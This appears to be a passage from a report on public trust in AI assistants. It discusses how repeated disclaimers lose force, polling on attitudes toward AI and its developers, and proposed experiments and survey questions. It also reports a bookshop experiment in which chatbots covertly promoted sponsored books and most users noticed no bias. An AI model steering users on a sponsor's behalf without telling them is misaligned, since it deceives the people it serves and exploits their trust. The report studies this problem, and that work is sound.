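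AI disclaimers are especially likely to lose their effect with repetition, because companies attach the same sentence to answers about recipes and chemotherapy. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that people may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, in which case the disclaimer could increase trust.

A warning that appears in every conversation also doesn't help users identify which ones to worry about, so they lose little by ignoring it. One that appeared only when a sponsor had given the assistant instructions would stay informative however often people saw it. The EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI produces a notice that appears every time. How quickly a warning about motives would lose its effect is still a guess, and *Safety Nudges* calls for longer trials in ordinary use.

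### Growing insight or general dislike

The recent negative ratings of AI could mean that people are beginning to see whose interests it serves, or that they dislike AI for other reasons and are no better at noticing when an assistant steers them.

The best evidence of insight is the 10-point rise Quinnipiac found in the share of people who say that those leading AI development don't represent their interests. The share who felt they didn't know enough to say fell by 8 points, so people seem to be forming an opinion on this question. Trust in AI's information stayed flat, but this doesn't rule out insight, because Orchinik and Rand's warning made people much harder to persuade without detectably lowering their trust in AI generally.

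The rest of the evidence fits dislike of AI better. Of the opinions in Quinnipiac's table, the expectation of job losses grew the most, and a person who expects AI to take her job will naturally say that its developers don't represent her. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust fell across nearly every kind of institution in Edelman's annual survey, including education and health care, so part of the change may have nothing to do with AI. Gallup found that Americans became less likely to say AI is worse than people at giving financial or medical advice, even as their opinion of AI worsened. Meanwhile, the share of US adults who use AI chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent in two years, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

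The bookshop experiment is better evidence than any poll because it measured whether people noticed being steered. Opinion of AI was already worsening when it took place in early 2026, yet most people whose chatbot was promoting sponsored books reported no bias. Dislike of AI might still offer some protection, but that kind of resistance applies to good advice as much as to bad. The people who rated an AI as less neutral than a trainee social worker also changed their minds less about COVID-19 vaccines.

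An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some people an honest assistant and others a secretly sponsored one for a year, then fully debriefing everyone. Suppose that in the first month 10 percent of the honest assistant's users and 20 percent of the sponsored one's say that it favours a seller. If the figures rise to 30 and 40 percent by the end, people have become more suspicious in general. If they move to 10 and 50 percent, people have learned to detect steering. The experiment could also test whether a lack of feedback prevents this learning, by showing a random half of the users an independent comparison of each product after they buy it.

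Pollsters could begin to study this at much lower cost by asking separately about errors, motives and dislike of AI, and repeating the questions each year. In January 2026, YouGov asked 8,306 Americans what they think AI tools prioritise when recommending products. If suspicion on that question grew among regular users while their fears about jobs stayed the same, that would be the first good sign in the polls that experience teaches people to question AI tools' motives.
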